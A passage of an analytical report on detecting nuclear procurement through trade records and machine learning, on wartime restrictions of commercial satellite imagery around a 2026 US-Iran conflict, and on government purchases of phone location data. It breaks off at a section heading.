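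Government tenders can help by naming the final customer. Margolin used more than 40,000 Indian tender records to find 222 companies that had worked for seven nuclear facilities outside international inspection. One company imported nine shipments of nuclear-grade graphite gaskets from China in 2018. The imports alone are weak evidence, since most modern graphite is nuclear-grade, but the tenders show the same company had won 25 orders to supply gaskets to Indian nuclear facilities, nine of which specified graphite. Even with both sets of records, Margolin could not confirm where the Chinese gaskets went.

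Such connections can also make ordinary trade look suspicious. Seven companies supplied a plant at Rattehalli that enriches uranium, possibly for weapons. They imported goods worth about $51 million between January 2017 and July 2019, while their orders from the plant came to $1.5 million. Even if they had filled those orders entirely with imports, about 97% of their imports by value would have gone to other customers.

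### From known buyers to unknown ones

The best-documented early attempt to search such records in bulk was a two-year pilot by C4ADS and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks. Arterburn and colleagues, who reported the results in 2021, found that searching for controlled goods by customs code was little use for discovering new buyers, because the codes are too broad. In Margolin's Indian data, about 8% of the 124,089 shipments to the main nuclear contractors, or nearly 10,000, had codes that might cover controlled goods. The label for one of the most common categories combined refrigerator compressors with knitted undergarments. Someone would have had to read each record to find the sensitive goods, and C4ADS did not have time.

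A more successful method started from companies instead of goods. Analysts took a list of known buyers, found their foreign suppliers, and then looked for other companies in the buyers' country that used the same suppliers. This works because only a few firms make some of the specialised goods, so a programme's front companies are likely to share suppliers.

Margolin tried this on more than four million Pakistani trade records covering more than three years. Margolin started with 55 companies, taken from US and Japanese government lists, that were known to have bought goods for Pakistan's uninspected nuclear facilities. These companies had 955 foreign suppliers. Adding those suppliers' other Pakistani customers produced a network of 3,080 companies connected by 35,872 shipments.

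That was far too many to investigate, so Margolin concentrated on the 33 suppliers that had served at least two of the known buyers. C4ADS examined these suppliers' other Pakistani customers, including what they bought, their addresses and their corporate connections. It judged that 46 companies not on any government list were at high risk of buying for the nuclear programme.

Arterburn and colleagues later mistakenly described all 3,080 companies as "new entities of concern in Pakistan". The total includes the foreign suppliers and apparently the 55 known buyers. If so, about 2,070 were other Pakistani companies, and Margolin considered only about 2% of those high-risk.

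Hong Kong companies sent only about 1.5% of the shipments to the known and high-risk buyers, but 73% of those shipments came from the most central suppliers in the network. One Hong Kong electronics company that was not on any government's list had supplied at least seven Pakistani companies on the US government's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain goods. It had also tried to buy ten tilt sensors from a manufacturer in New York. These sensors can be used in missiles, but also in antennas and factory equipment.

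During the research, the US Commerce Department added to the Entity List at least six companies that C4ADS had identified as particularly high-risk.

### Two machine-learning models

Following these connections by hand took a lot of skilled work, so the pilot also tested machine learning models. One was the random forest mentioned earlier, which flagged up to twice as many shipments by known companies as a name search did. A random forest is a large set of decision trees. Each tree sorts a record using a series of simple questions, and the model combines the trees' answers by vote.

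Training such a model normally takes examples of both right and wrong matches. The team knew that some shipments belonged to listed companies, but some of the others might also have been theirs, recorded under a different spelling. It used positive-unlabelled learning, which treats the remaining records as unknown instead of as wrong matches. The model found about 12,000 extra shipments and saved about 200 hours of data preparation.

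The model flagged 46 of the 6,179 new shipments in one weekly batch. Analysts reviewed them in about an hour and rejected two. They then investigated a ship that had carried several of the remaining 44, and found that it had also delivered goods to companies suspected of supplying a weapons programme. They sent out a report within two days of the shipments' arrival. But the model did poorly at finding companies that were not already known.

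The team used an autoencoder for that. This model compresses each record and then tries to rebuild the original from the compressed version. It becomes good at rebuilding the kinds of record it has seen often, and makes larger errors on unfamiliar ones. Banks use the same technique to look for credit card fraud.

The team trained the autoencoder on all shipments except those of companies with reported links to a weapons programme. It then ran the model on the full set of 4.3 million records. Analysts looked for shipments by unknown companies where the model's error was as large as it was for known high-risk shipments. This gave them 50 leads, and the US government added at least four of the companies to the Entity List during the project.

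One lead was a company about 30 minutes from a laboratory and enrichment plant connected with a nuclear weapons programme. It had imported lathes, heat exchangers, valves and measuring devices, but analysts found no trace of it online or in company registries. The supplier method had missed the company because it had no recorded trade with any company already linked to a weapons programme. The US government later took action against two of the company's foreign suppliers.

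### How reliable were the leads?

Four of the 50 leads, or 8%, were listed companies. That is much better than chance, since 50 randomly chosen importers would probably have included none. The other 46 may have included front companies that officials had not yet noticed or did not want to alert, as well as innocent businesses with unusual orders. Arterburn and colleagues do not report what became of those 46.

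The six companies from the supplier method don't give a success rate, because neither report gives the number of companies C4ADS considered particularly high-risk when the government acted. If the government listed the six before publication, they could not have been among Margolin's final 46, which were all unlisted. The total is also slightly unclear, since Arterburn and colleagues say the government listed "at least ten" companies that the pilot had identified, while NTI's *Detecting Proliferation Risks through Public Data* says "as many as ten".

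We also do not know how many front companies the models missed. One way to estimate this would be to count the relevant companies that the government listed during the project and see how many the models had already flagged. The published results do not include this comparison, and they do not show whether officials acted on C4ADS's leads or found the companies independently.

Even independent agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems. The pilot relied largely on government lists to identify the traits of suspicious companies, and then used later additions to those lists as confirmation. If officials also search for companies that share suppliers with listed ones, they could find the same companies as C4ADS and miss others that C4ADS also missed.

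Analysts accepted 44 of the 46 shipments the model flagged in the weekly batch, which suggests a precision of 96%. But they seem to have checked only whether each shipment involved a known company. By that standard, flagging such a company's order of office furniture would count as correct, even though the furniture is harmless.

The autoencoder's "normal" training data excluded only companies that someone had already reported, so any undiscovered front companies remained in the data. If such a company traded often enough, the model could learn to treat its shipments as ordinary. The model also flags anything unfamiliar, which might include a hospital's first order of a new kind of scanner.

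To measure the false-alarm rate, someone would have to investigate all the leads and a random sample of companies that the models ignored. Outsiders could do only part of this. Margolin points out that export licences are not public, so trade data seldom show whether a sale was illegal. Smuggled goods never appear in customs records. Margolin also notes that the study looked for unknown buyers in a known programme, and expects an entirely unknown programme to be much harder to find.

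### Chemicals, biology and AI chips

Online marketplaces contain similar clues about chemical weapons, and a language model can recognise the same substance under different trade names. But a listing shows only that someone is offering the chemical, not who buys it. Many substances that could go into a chemical weapon are also common in industry, so a search for suspicious buyers would also need sales or shipping records.

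For biological weapons, there may be too few known buyers to start from. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, Bajema and Zarka (2025) note that documented cases are rare and that the technology overlaps heavily with ordinary medicine and agriculture. A laboratory making a vaccine may buy much of the same equipment as one making a weapon. The supplier method would therefore connect mostly innocent laboratories to each other.

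Smuggled AI chips are more like nuclear parts. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have tried to get around the rules by buying through companies in other countries. Only a few firms make such chips, and investigators can start with some known buyers on the Entity List. A newly formed company that imports many servers would be worth checking, and satellite images could show whether its address has a building that could hold them. However, a customs record that lists "servers" doesn't show which chips are inside. Chips are also small enough to move without the heavy freight that a machine tool requires.

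### Inspectors, laboratories and language models

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not using civilian nuclear material to make weapons. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and other field checks and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also uses scientific papers, news, government records, trade databases and social media. These sources are particularly important for finding sites a government has not declared.

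The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that a team for each state works out the possible routes to material for a weapon and estimates how long each would take. The agency calls a route near-term if it would take two years or less, and long-term if five years or more. Short routes and those involving the most sensitive materials get more attention. This method helps analysts decide what to look for. If one route would require a secret enrichment plant, for example, they can ask whether the country has the equipment and industry to build one, and look for signs that it is doing so.

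The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), which summarizes a workshop with 30 outside experts, says AI already helps find and rank open-source material and review surveillance camera footage. It also says AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors or recommend conclusions about whether a state is complying. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has denied that the agency blindly follows an AI platform's conclusions, Citizen Portal reports. But AI's ranking can influence which documents analysts read.

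The workshop experts preferred small models for well-defined tasks, and systems that cite the passages they use, because they expect language models to keep fabricating information. Even a simple task like finding locations in open-source text can go wrong, because several towns may share a name and some descriptions are vague or false. *Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models*, from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, tested how well models could do this task and combined their answers with authoritative geographic data. Without such a check, an analyst could study satellite images of the wrong town.

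Pan and Cheng (2025) describe other American work in *Unleashing AI for Peace*. Two national laboratories are developing a model to spot irregularities in data from reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The model could alert inspectors if someone is diverting material. The US National Nuclear Security Administration is also developing tools to identify illicit procurement and to track research that might be useful for weapons.

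Pan and Cheng also expect language models to help enforce export controls. They suggest that models could advise companies on the rules, flag controlled goods, investigate customers and help customs officers recognise sensitive items in pictures. Earlier expert systems for export control struggled to answer questions reliably, and current models understand language much better. But Pan and Cheng report no test of a language model doing this work. Their business example is Toshiba, which uses machine learning to compare customers' names with export control lists. A language model can't supply details that are missing from a record.

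Open sources also cannot replace access to a site. Iran let inspectors return to its Bushehr power plant in August 2025, but the IAEA (2026) later reported that it was still offering to discuss access to the nuclear facilities affected by the attacks that year. Satellites could photograph damage and vehicles at those sites but could not measure how much enriched uranium was stored underground.

### Will evasion or detection improve faster?

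Allison and Herzog built a simple mathematical model of the race between hiding and finding a nuclear programme. They define the proliferator's advantage as

Advantage = evasion − detection

Allison and Herzog start evasion at 20 and detection at 50 on an invented scale, so evasion's advantage begins at 20 − 50 = −30. They chose these values to reflect a general view that detection is well ahead, and they present the model as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast.

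Evasion grows quickly at first and then levels off towards a ceiling of 120. After *t* years it is 120 / (1 + 5e^(−*gt*)), where *g* is the growth rate. Detection jumps by five points in year three and four in year seven. In an alternative "moonshot" programme, governments raise detection by 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six.

The chance of detecting a secret programme is

0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(*k* × advantage))

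Here *k* is 0.4, or 0.6 with the moonshot. The chance never falls below 10%, and is 55% when the two sides are level. The model assumes that states attempt a secret programme about once every 20 years. In another version, that rate rises up to fourfold if evasion gets far enough ahead to tempt more states.

The table shows the chance that at least one programme goes undetected within ten years.

| Scenario | Doubling time for evasion | Ordinary upgrades | Moonshot | Ordinary upgrades, more attempts | Moonshot, more attempts |
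|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

With ordinary upgrades, evasion overtakes detection after about six years in the slowest scenario and about 13 months in the fastest. The slowest scenario assumes AI levels off at the ability of a capable graduate student, a level models have since passed.

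Allison and Herzog expect evasion to improve faster than detection, mainly because of how each is funded. Companies earn money by making general-purpose models better at science and engineering, and a weapons programme can use the same models. Detection equipment has few customers and depends on government budgets. Detection has also tended to improve only after a crisis. For example, the IAEA gained broader inspection powers after the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had a large secret programme. Even when a promising tool exists, concerns about sovereignty, commercial secrecy and testing may delay its use for years.

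The results depend heavily on the chosen numbers. The moonshot raises detection to 82, while evasion can reach 120, so the moonshot was bound to fail in the fastest scenario. In the slowest scenario, evasion reaches about 80 after ten years and would overtake detection about four months later, so the near-zero risk in that row depends on stopping the calculation at ten years.

Some of the probabilities are also hard to believe. The formula gives a chance of detection above 99.99% at the starting advantage of −30, although the IAEA aims for about 90% and largely missed Iraq's programme. Allison and Herzog say that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but by their formula it would reduce the expected number of undetected programmes by only about 6%.

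A more basic problem is that the evasion score combines the ability to build a weapon with the ability to hide one. An AI that helps engineers design a warhead does not make an enrichment plant smaller or remove its purchases from customs records. AI might help hide a program indirectly, for instance if AI and 3D printing let a country make parts it would otherwise have to import. Allison and Herzog expect this, but they base their growth rates on general trends in computing and AI, not on any measure of how well states can hide.

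Pan and Cheng are more hopeful, because AI can also make it easier to find suspicious purchases and activity at nuclear sites. They agree that companies have too little reason to build such tools. They propose a tax on AI models that rises with the risk that a model will help someone make a weapon, and credits for companies that contribute to detection. They acknowledge that this risk would be difficult to measure.

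Bajema and Zarka expect AI to change weapons development incrementally. The US Defense Department funded their year-long study, which drew on surveys, interviews and a workshop with specialists. A nuclear programme still needs scarce materials, special facilities and skilled people, and the specialists thought well-resourced states would benefit most from AI. The findings are expert opinion and could date quickly, but the physical limits the specialists identified matter for detection.

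AI probably helps more at present with finding purchases and large plants than with hiding them, because it already reads and matches records well. Allison and Herzog's argument is stronger for weapon design, which was always hard to see from outside. Their warning about slow institutions also applies to the tools in the pilot. Arterburn and colleagues found that limited resources and bureaucracy were already making it hard for the IAEA to combine more kinds of data.

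### How proliferators may respond

Arterburn and colleagues warn that governments may restrict access to trade data, publish it in formats that are harder to collect, or leave out details. Margolin adds that in rare cases corrupt or politically motivated officials may misreport shipments or fail to record them. But secrecy also hurts the businesses and economic planners who use trade records.

Buyers can change their behaviour too. When a government lists a front company, the people behind it learn that they need another. The replacement may keep some of the old suppliers, since it is easier to set up a new company than to find a new source of specialised equipment. Arterburn and colleagues therefore suggest studying how routes and suppliers change after a listing.

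AI could also make false records more convincing. Bajema and Zarka mention false credentials as one way it might help someone acquire materials. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, warns about fake information and manipulated satellite images. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, a paper for an IAEA symposium, extends the concern to scientific literature. A false paper might hide real work or make a harmless laboratory look dangerous. Inspectors could lose weeks on the wrong site, and a government could be wrongly accused of breaking a treaty.

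Analysts can reduce the risk by obtaining satellite images directly from the company that took them and comparing them with another company's images of the same place. They have fewer ways to check a shipment record if the government they suspect holds the only original.

### Companies wrongly named

Margolin says that naming a company in the report does not imply that it broke any law. The Deccan Herald repeated this but noted that earlier C4ADS reports had often led to action by law enforcement. Even before any such action, a bank or supplier could refuse to deal with a company just because its name appears in a report about nuclear smuggling, since losing one customer costs less than a possible sanctions case.

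Much of the evidence concerns a company's connections, which may be innocent. Two businesses may use the same supplier because it is cheap, or share an address because both rent space in the same office building. Suppliers may be innocent too. Margolin notes that foreign firms selling to Indian contractors may not know that the goods are going to an uninspected nuclear facility.

Labels can lose their caveats as documents copy them, as happened with the 3,080 companies. Suppose a compliance firm added all of them to its screening software as entities of concern. A Pakistani textile mill that once bought a valve from a large German manufacturer could then have its payments blocked and might never learn why. Companies can ask the US government to remove them from the Entity List, but not every private database that has copied a report offers a similar procedure.

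*Navigating Ethical Dilemmas in Open Source Information Analysis*, another paper for an IAEA symposium, proposes a code of ethics for nonprofits and inspection bodies that do this work. A sensible rule would be to let companies respond before publication, although that could warn a real front company. Investigators could instead pass weaker leads privately to the authorities. This would spare an innocent company the publicity, but the company could still lose an export licence or a shipment without seeing the evidence against it. Analysts would also lose one of the main advantages of open sources that Arterburn and colleagues describe, the ability to share findings with the banks and manufacturers best placed to stop a sale.

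## Tracking armed forces, and control over satellite images

Methods used to find front companies can also be used to track armed forces. On January 30, 2026, a month before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, the Chinese newspaper Global Times published detailed pictures of American aircraft and ships gathering at bases in the Middle East. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the pictures came from MizarVision, a Chinese company that uses AI to analyse open-source satellite images.

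MizarVision reportedly owns no satellites. It took commercial images, used AI to label the aircraft and ships in them, and combined the results with the ADS-B and AIS signals that aircraft and ships broadcast. Images show parked aircraft even when their transmitters are off, and the signals can show where a refuelling plane came from and when it left. With both, an analyst can watch a base fill up over several weeks and guess what the forces there are preparing for.

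Software can mislabel aircraft in satellite images. In an image with 50-centimetre pixels, an F-35A fighter is about 31 pixels long, only about one pixel longer than an F-16, so the software has to tell them apart by shape.

### What US officials allege

MizarVision kept publishing after the war began on February 28. On May 8 the US government imposed sanctions on it and two other Chinese companies. The US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a different reason for each.

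| Company | What the State Department says it did |
|---|---|
| MizarVision | Published open-source images detailing US military activity during the war |
| The Earth Eye | Provided satellite images to Iran during the war |
| Chang Guang | Collected images of US and allied bases to support Iranian requests, and earlier supplied images to the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen |

Outsiders can confirm that MizarVision published the images. In its notice, the department gave no evidence for its allegations about the other two. It also did not say that MizarVision sent Iran anything, or that Iran used the company's pictures to choose a target. Yet it sanctioned MizarVision under a provision that covers arms-related services or assistance to Iran. The department may have intelligence that it did not publish, but its published description of MizarVision would also fit some of what American newspapers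 did during the war.

Later accounts leave out some of this detail. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, says the United States punished all three firms for providing satellite images to Iran. It also notes press reports that Iran received images from China and targeting data from Russia. The Financial Times found that one of the other two firms had built and launched a satellite that Iran acquired in 2024. If these reports are right, Iran had better sources than MizarVision's public posts, and it would be very hard to prove that the posts guided any particular strike.

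### From a four-day delay to an indefinite hold

American companies had already begun to restrict access to their own images. Planet Labs, based in San Francisco, was the most important of these companies for journalists. Its more than 200 satellites photograph most of the Earth's land once a day, and customers normally receive the images within hours.

On March 6 Planet announced that it would delay new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by 96 hours. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that, according to the company, the delay did not cover Iran. But Hvylya, citing The Economist, describes a researcher who found that same day that pictures of the Iranian coast he had viewed the day before were gone. A few days later Planet extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases, to stop adversaries from using the images to target allied personnel and civilians.

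On April 4 the hold became indefinite. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that Planet told customers the US government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold pictures of the conflict region. Planet withheld everything it had taken since March 9 and expected to do so until the conflict ended. It promised case-by-case exceptions for urgent needs or the public interest.

In March both Planet and its main American competitor, Vantor, said no government had ordered them to restrict access, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. In April Planet changed its explanation and described a government request. Vantor still said officials had not contacted it about the latest restrictions, New Space Economy (2026) reports, which is hard to reconcile with a request to "all" providers. Vantor's own controls already limited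 who could order new images or buy old ones of places where US and allied forces were operating. Satellogic, a smaller firm, put Iran on a list of places with extra checks on buyers and limits on ordinary sales, according to ISS Tracker's *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap*.

### Shutter control

The US government could have tried to order the hold. Since 1992, every American company that operates commercial imaging satellites has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). A condition of the licence, known as shutter control, lets the government make the company withhold images for national security reasons. CJR explains that such an order largely avoids challenges under the First Amendment, which protects the press, because it applies to a satellite company rather than a news publisher.

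The government has never formally invoked this power. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, only one commercial satellite could photograph the country in high resolution, so the Pentagon bought all its available time. KeepTrack calls this "buy-to-deny". It would be much harder today because so many satellites are in orbit, some of them Chinese.

A separate law bars American companies from selling images of Israel or the occupied Palestinian territories above a certain sharpness (Michigan Public, 2023). NOAA relaxed the limit from two metres per pixel to 40 centimetres after acknowledging that twelve companies in eight countries already sold sharper images than it allowed. A car is about two pixels long at the old limit and eleven at the new one.

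NOAA changed its rules again in 2020, recognising that foreign satellites can collect much of the same data. The updated rules require any restriction to apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". An indefinite hold over much of the Middle East would be difficult to defend under that standard, but a voluntary request doesn't have to meet it.

In theory, Planet was free to refuse. But in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See*, a New York Times opinion video (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), the researcher Ollie Ballinger argues that the US government is these companies' biggest customer and that its requests carry "a lot of weight". Defence and intelligence work is the fastest-growing part of Planet's business and grew by more than half last year. This influence may be why officials asked instead of giving an order, though none has said so. Several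 agencies declined to comment to CJR or did not reply.

Satellite companies had restricted images before 2026, with less publicity. Planet and Vantor, then called Maxar, limited or delayed images of the region around Gaza after October 2023. In 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit pictures of its territory, because it feared that Russia would exploit them. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told CJR that the only difference in 2026 was that the public knew. His comment somewhat understates the change, since CJR describes the area and length of the 2026 restrictions as unprecedented.

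### The Minab school strike

Journalists had used these images heavily in the first week of the war. On March 2 CNN published a picture of a smoking operations centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the attack.

The best-known case is the missile strike on a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The February 28 strike killed about 175 people, most of them children, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). The school was next to a military compound. Foreign reporters could not get to the site, so teams at the New York Times, Bellingcat, the Washington Post and the BBC studied satellite images and showed that a precision weapon had hit the school, Storybench reports.

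Several news organisations concluded that the United States had probably carried out the strike, apparently by mistake. The Pentagon at first disputed this. By early April many outlets were reporting that a US military investigation had found that American forces had fired a Tomahawk missile at the school. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Congress that the investigation was still open. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

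Satellite images can show what a missile hit and how precisely, but not who fired it. Images of the strike were available early because Planet's first delay began six days after it. Under a four-day delay, a picture from February 28 would have appeared on March 4, and under a 14-day delay, on March 14. If the April rules had applied from the start, customers would have waited until July unless Planet made an exception.

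Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, argues that the first 24 to 72 hours matter most, because governments are still disputing what happened. Without early images, he told CJR, the school strike could have become "a contested claim rather than a documented event". If so, even the four-day delay does harm. A later image can still correct the record, but by then a false account may have spread widely and people may have cleared the site.

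### What researchers used instead

Investigators turned first to Copernicus, the European Union's satellite programme, whose images are free. The New York Times used them to show the scale of Israel's destruction of towns in southern Lebanon. Reuters identified a suspected oil spill covering dozens of square kilometres near Kharg Island, Iran's main oil port. Bellingcat used a tool that searches radar data from the Sentinel-1 satellite for signs of damage across Iran and the Gulf.

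These images are much less sharp than Planet's best. At Sentinel-2's ten metres per pixel, a 30-metre building is only three pixels long. An analyst may see that a building is gone but not whether it was a clinic or a warehouse. For this reason, Ballinger's own tool for monitoring destruction in Gaza combined European images with sharper American ones. According to *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), a summary of the video, the restrictions make it hard to identify the destroyed buildings and the weapons used.

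Some newsrooms paid the European company Airbus a few hundred dollars per image for sharper pictures. Others bought through resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany. The journalist Chris Osieck and colleagues investigated Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran for New Lines Magazine. They used weather satellites to model smoke and wind, and matched the results with social media videos whose locations they had worked out. The magazine bought Airbus images when they needed more detail.

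The Washington Post used satellite images released by Iran, one of the countries at war. Iran said they showed more than a hundred successful strikes on sites used by the United States and its partners. Because Iran had an obvious motive to exaggerate, the reporters compared its images with the latest high-resolution Planet images they could get and with newer but lower-resolution Copernicus ones. The comparisons suggested that the Iranian images were genuine.

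The reporters also searched older Planet images and found ten damaged or destroyed structures that Iran had not shown. In total, they counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 US military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. The method works well for confirming damage but is little help in estimating how often Iran missed, because governments do not usually publish pictures of their failures. It also depended on an archive of recent Planet images, which becomes less useful the longer a hold lasts.

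Other work had no good substitute for Planet's daily coverage, which helped Bellingcat follow ships that smuggled stolen grain and hid or falsified their AIS positions. A single picture from Airbus costs little, but the buyer needs to know where and when to look. Daily images of a whole region let researchers find events that nobody had reported.

### The risk to troops and the cost to everyone else

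Recent satellite images can endanger troops by showing where aircraft are parked or which buildings are in use. How useful an image is for targeting depends on its age and on what it shows. A warship sailing at 20 knots can be almost 900 kilometres away a day later, so a 96-hour delay makes an image nearly useless for hitting it. A fuel depot does not move, so an attacker can target it with an image from before the war, and later restrictions cannot recall that image.

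Sam Lair, a weapons researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepted the need to prevent the use of commercial images for targeting. But he told CJR that "a two-week delay solves the targeting problem" and doubted that an indefinite hold did. Two weeks is long enough for most aircraft, ships and mobile air defences to have moved.

A two-week delay does not protect all sensitive information. After an attack, a two-week-old image could still show Iran whether it had destroyed a radar and whether engineers had repaired it. A long run of old images could also show a unit's habits, such as where it parks its aircraft. These are good reasons to withhold images of certain bases for longer, but much weaker reasons to withhold images of an entire region.

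CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American satellite company, but Iran could have bought them through an intermediary, and outsiders would probably never learn of it. The evidence that Iran had other sources is stronger. Evan Hill, one of the Post reporters, said the project had taught him how good Iran's own targeting was. If Iran could already see the bases, withholding American images did less to protect the troops and mainly kept the public from seeing the damage.

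Lair guessed that officials wanted to prevent more embarrassing discoveries. Bill Greer, a former project manager at Maxar, also believed that the aim was to restrict the public's view. The Post's count fits that explanation but does not prove it, because officials may sincerely fear for their troops even if they are also glad that nobody can count the damage.

Civilians lost images they needed for other purposes. Murphy reports in *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure* that humanitarian organisations raised concerns with BBC Verify. Ballinger mentions the use of images to assess what refugees need, check the safety of camps, and monitor Iran's nuclear programme. In southern Lebanon, displaced families have bought satellite images to find out whether their homes are still standing, some by pooling money with neighbours, according to Arab News' *Unable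 to return, displaced southern Lebanese turn to satellite images* (2026).

A two-week delay would have let most of this work continue, though not the breaking news coverage that Strick describes. Tiered access, in which vetted aid groups and newsrooms receive images of civilian areas sooner, could have helped with that coverage too. Planet's case-by-case exceptions were a step in this direction, but the company decided who qualified, and it was under pressure from its largest customer.

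Emily Tripp, who directs the conflict monitor Airwars, warns that people in power are starting to believe accounts of civilian harm only when expensive satellite pictures support them. If so, withholding images also makes witnesses less likely to be believed, even though their testimony may be just as true without them.

### Restrictions in November and December 2026

Planet lifted much of its hold on images at the beginning of July. It restored about 250,000 images taken since March 9, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026). InternetUA's *Супутник показав ступінь пошкодження військових і ядерних об’єктів Ірану* (2026) reports that they cover nearly 800 places in Iran. The BBC studied the areas around Isfahan and Bushehr and found that at least 60 facilities at one air base appeared heavily damaged. On July 7, the United States resumed its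 attacks on Iran.

Restrictions remain, but they seem looser than in April. On October 1 Bellingcat published more recent pictures of Gaza than those on Google Maps (Godin 2026, *Viral Google Maps Images Shared Widely This Week Show Gaza Ruins*). Five days later the US image reseller Apollo Mapping wrote in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the zones where it could not deliver sharp images had "shrunk significantly" in recent weeks. It invited customers to send in their area of interest for it to check.

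In November Ballinger still described limits over wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where US forces are not officially stationed. On November 30 Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that Planet's restrictions affected Gaza and southern Lebanon, where satellite images help people assess civilian damage. On December 2 NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) also described companies restricting access. It relies on the New York Times, as Abdel-Ghani does, so it is not separate evidence of a new round of restrictions.

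The free European images are no longer fully open either. In May US officials asked the EU to delay Copernicus images of the Gulf, and in July the EU agreed to hold them for 24 hours, according to Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026). Two weeks after publishing the decision, the EU declared it void. But in late October Bellingcat found that images of Gaza City, the Israeli coast and part of the West Bank had been arriving more than 24 hours late since March, before the US request. It identified delays in four regions, from the eastern Mediterranean to the Gulf of Oman.

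On November 5 the European Commission admitted to "restrictive measures" but would not confirm which places they covered, according to Agence France-Presse's *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). A day's delay matters fairly little for measuring an oil spill or the destruction of a town. The secrecy may do more damage, because a researcher who finds no new image cannot tell whether the satellite missed the place or an official withheld it.

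The United States may tighten control further. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies with government contracts. Kevin O'Connell, a specialist in commercial space policy, noted that China could easily supply pictures of the same areas, NEWSru.co.il reports. Some experts told CJR that the restrictions could push customers towards suppliers outside the United States. Greer has co-founded a nonprofit, Common Space, that hopes to launch a satellite for journalists and aid groups from a country beyond US control, though it still has to raise the money. If many customers move abroad, the US government will have less influence over who can get satellite images of future wars.

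## Governments combining data about their own residents

The US government buys large amounts of data about people in the United States. A phone's location can pass from an app to a data broker and then to an agency. Software can combine it with official files, and an officer can use the result to decide whom to stop. Public records document each of these steps, but they do not follow any single person or data set through all of them. The evidence about location data comes mostly from the military and the police, while the evidence about officers acting on combined files comes mostly from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people. ICE buys phone locations and uses software that combines records, but published documents do not show whether the locations go into that software.

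### From an app to an agency

In February 2020 the Wall Street Journal revealed that ICE was buying location data from a digital marketing firm, which had obtained it from ordinary apps such as games and weather services. Citizen Lab calls this the first confirmation that US agencies bought such data. Later that year, Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to data from several apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. Users had good reason to share their location with that app, because prayer times depend on it.

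The military often buys data through intermediaries. One company that sold to it this way claimed to collect data from 40 million phones, using code in 400 apps. Several branches have also reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. Some records include people's browsing histories and the contents of their messages.

Navy intelligence bought Webloc, Penlink's location tool, in 2021, and the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command did so in 2022. A Navy contract document describes continuous monitoring of advertising IDs, which the system could combine with data from phone networks. The Pentagon admits that it buys commercial data but has given only general reasons and has not said how much it buys. The military held data about Americans, since the Defense Intelligence Agency kept a separate database for phones in the United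 States, but the purchases do not prove that it followed particular Americans. Agencies maintain that they need no warrant for data they buy.

In 2023 an internal report at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, found that ICE and other DHS agencies had broken federal law when they bought phone location data. ICE said it stopped using the data late that year. But in September 2025 it bought new licences for Webloc and for Tangles, the social media tool that Webloc plugs into, to support investigations of cross-border crime. In March 2026, 72 members of Congress called for an investigation of such purchases by ICE and other agencies.

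### From a phone to a suspect

Police in Tucson, Arizona, described in an internal report how they used advertising IDs to investigate a series of thefts and burglaries. They searched for phones that had been near the crimes and found an apartment that the phones returned to after each one. They also identified a bar where the suspect worked and a woman who turned out to be his former girlfriend. This is one of the few public accounts of advertising data leading police to a suspect, and it shows that the method can work. It also shows that a search can identify people whose only connection to a crime is a past relationship with a suspect.

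Tucson's police wrote that they had bought the software for sex trafficking investigations, with money from a state border security fund. But they used it to investigate the theft of "thousands of dollars of cigarettes" and to monitor protests when presidential and vice-presidential candidates visited. Software that covers everybody's phones costs no more to use in a theft investigation than in a trafficking one, so the original justification did little to limit its use.

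### What goes into ELITE

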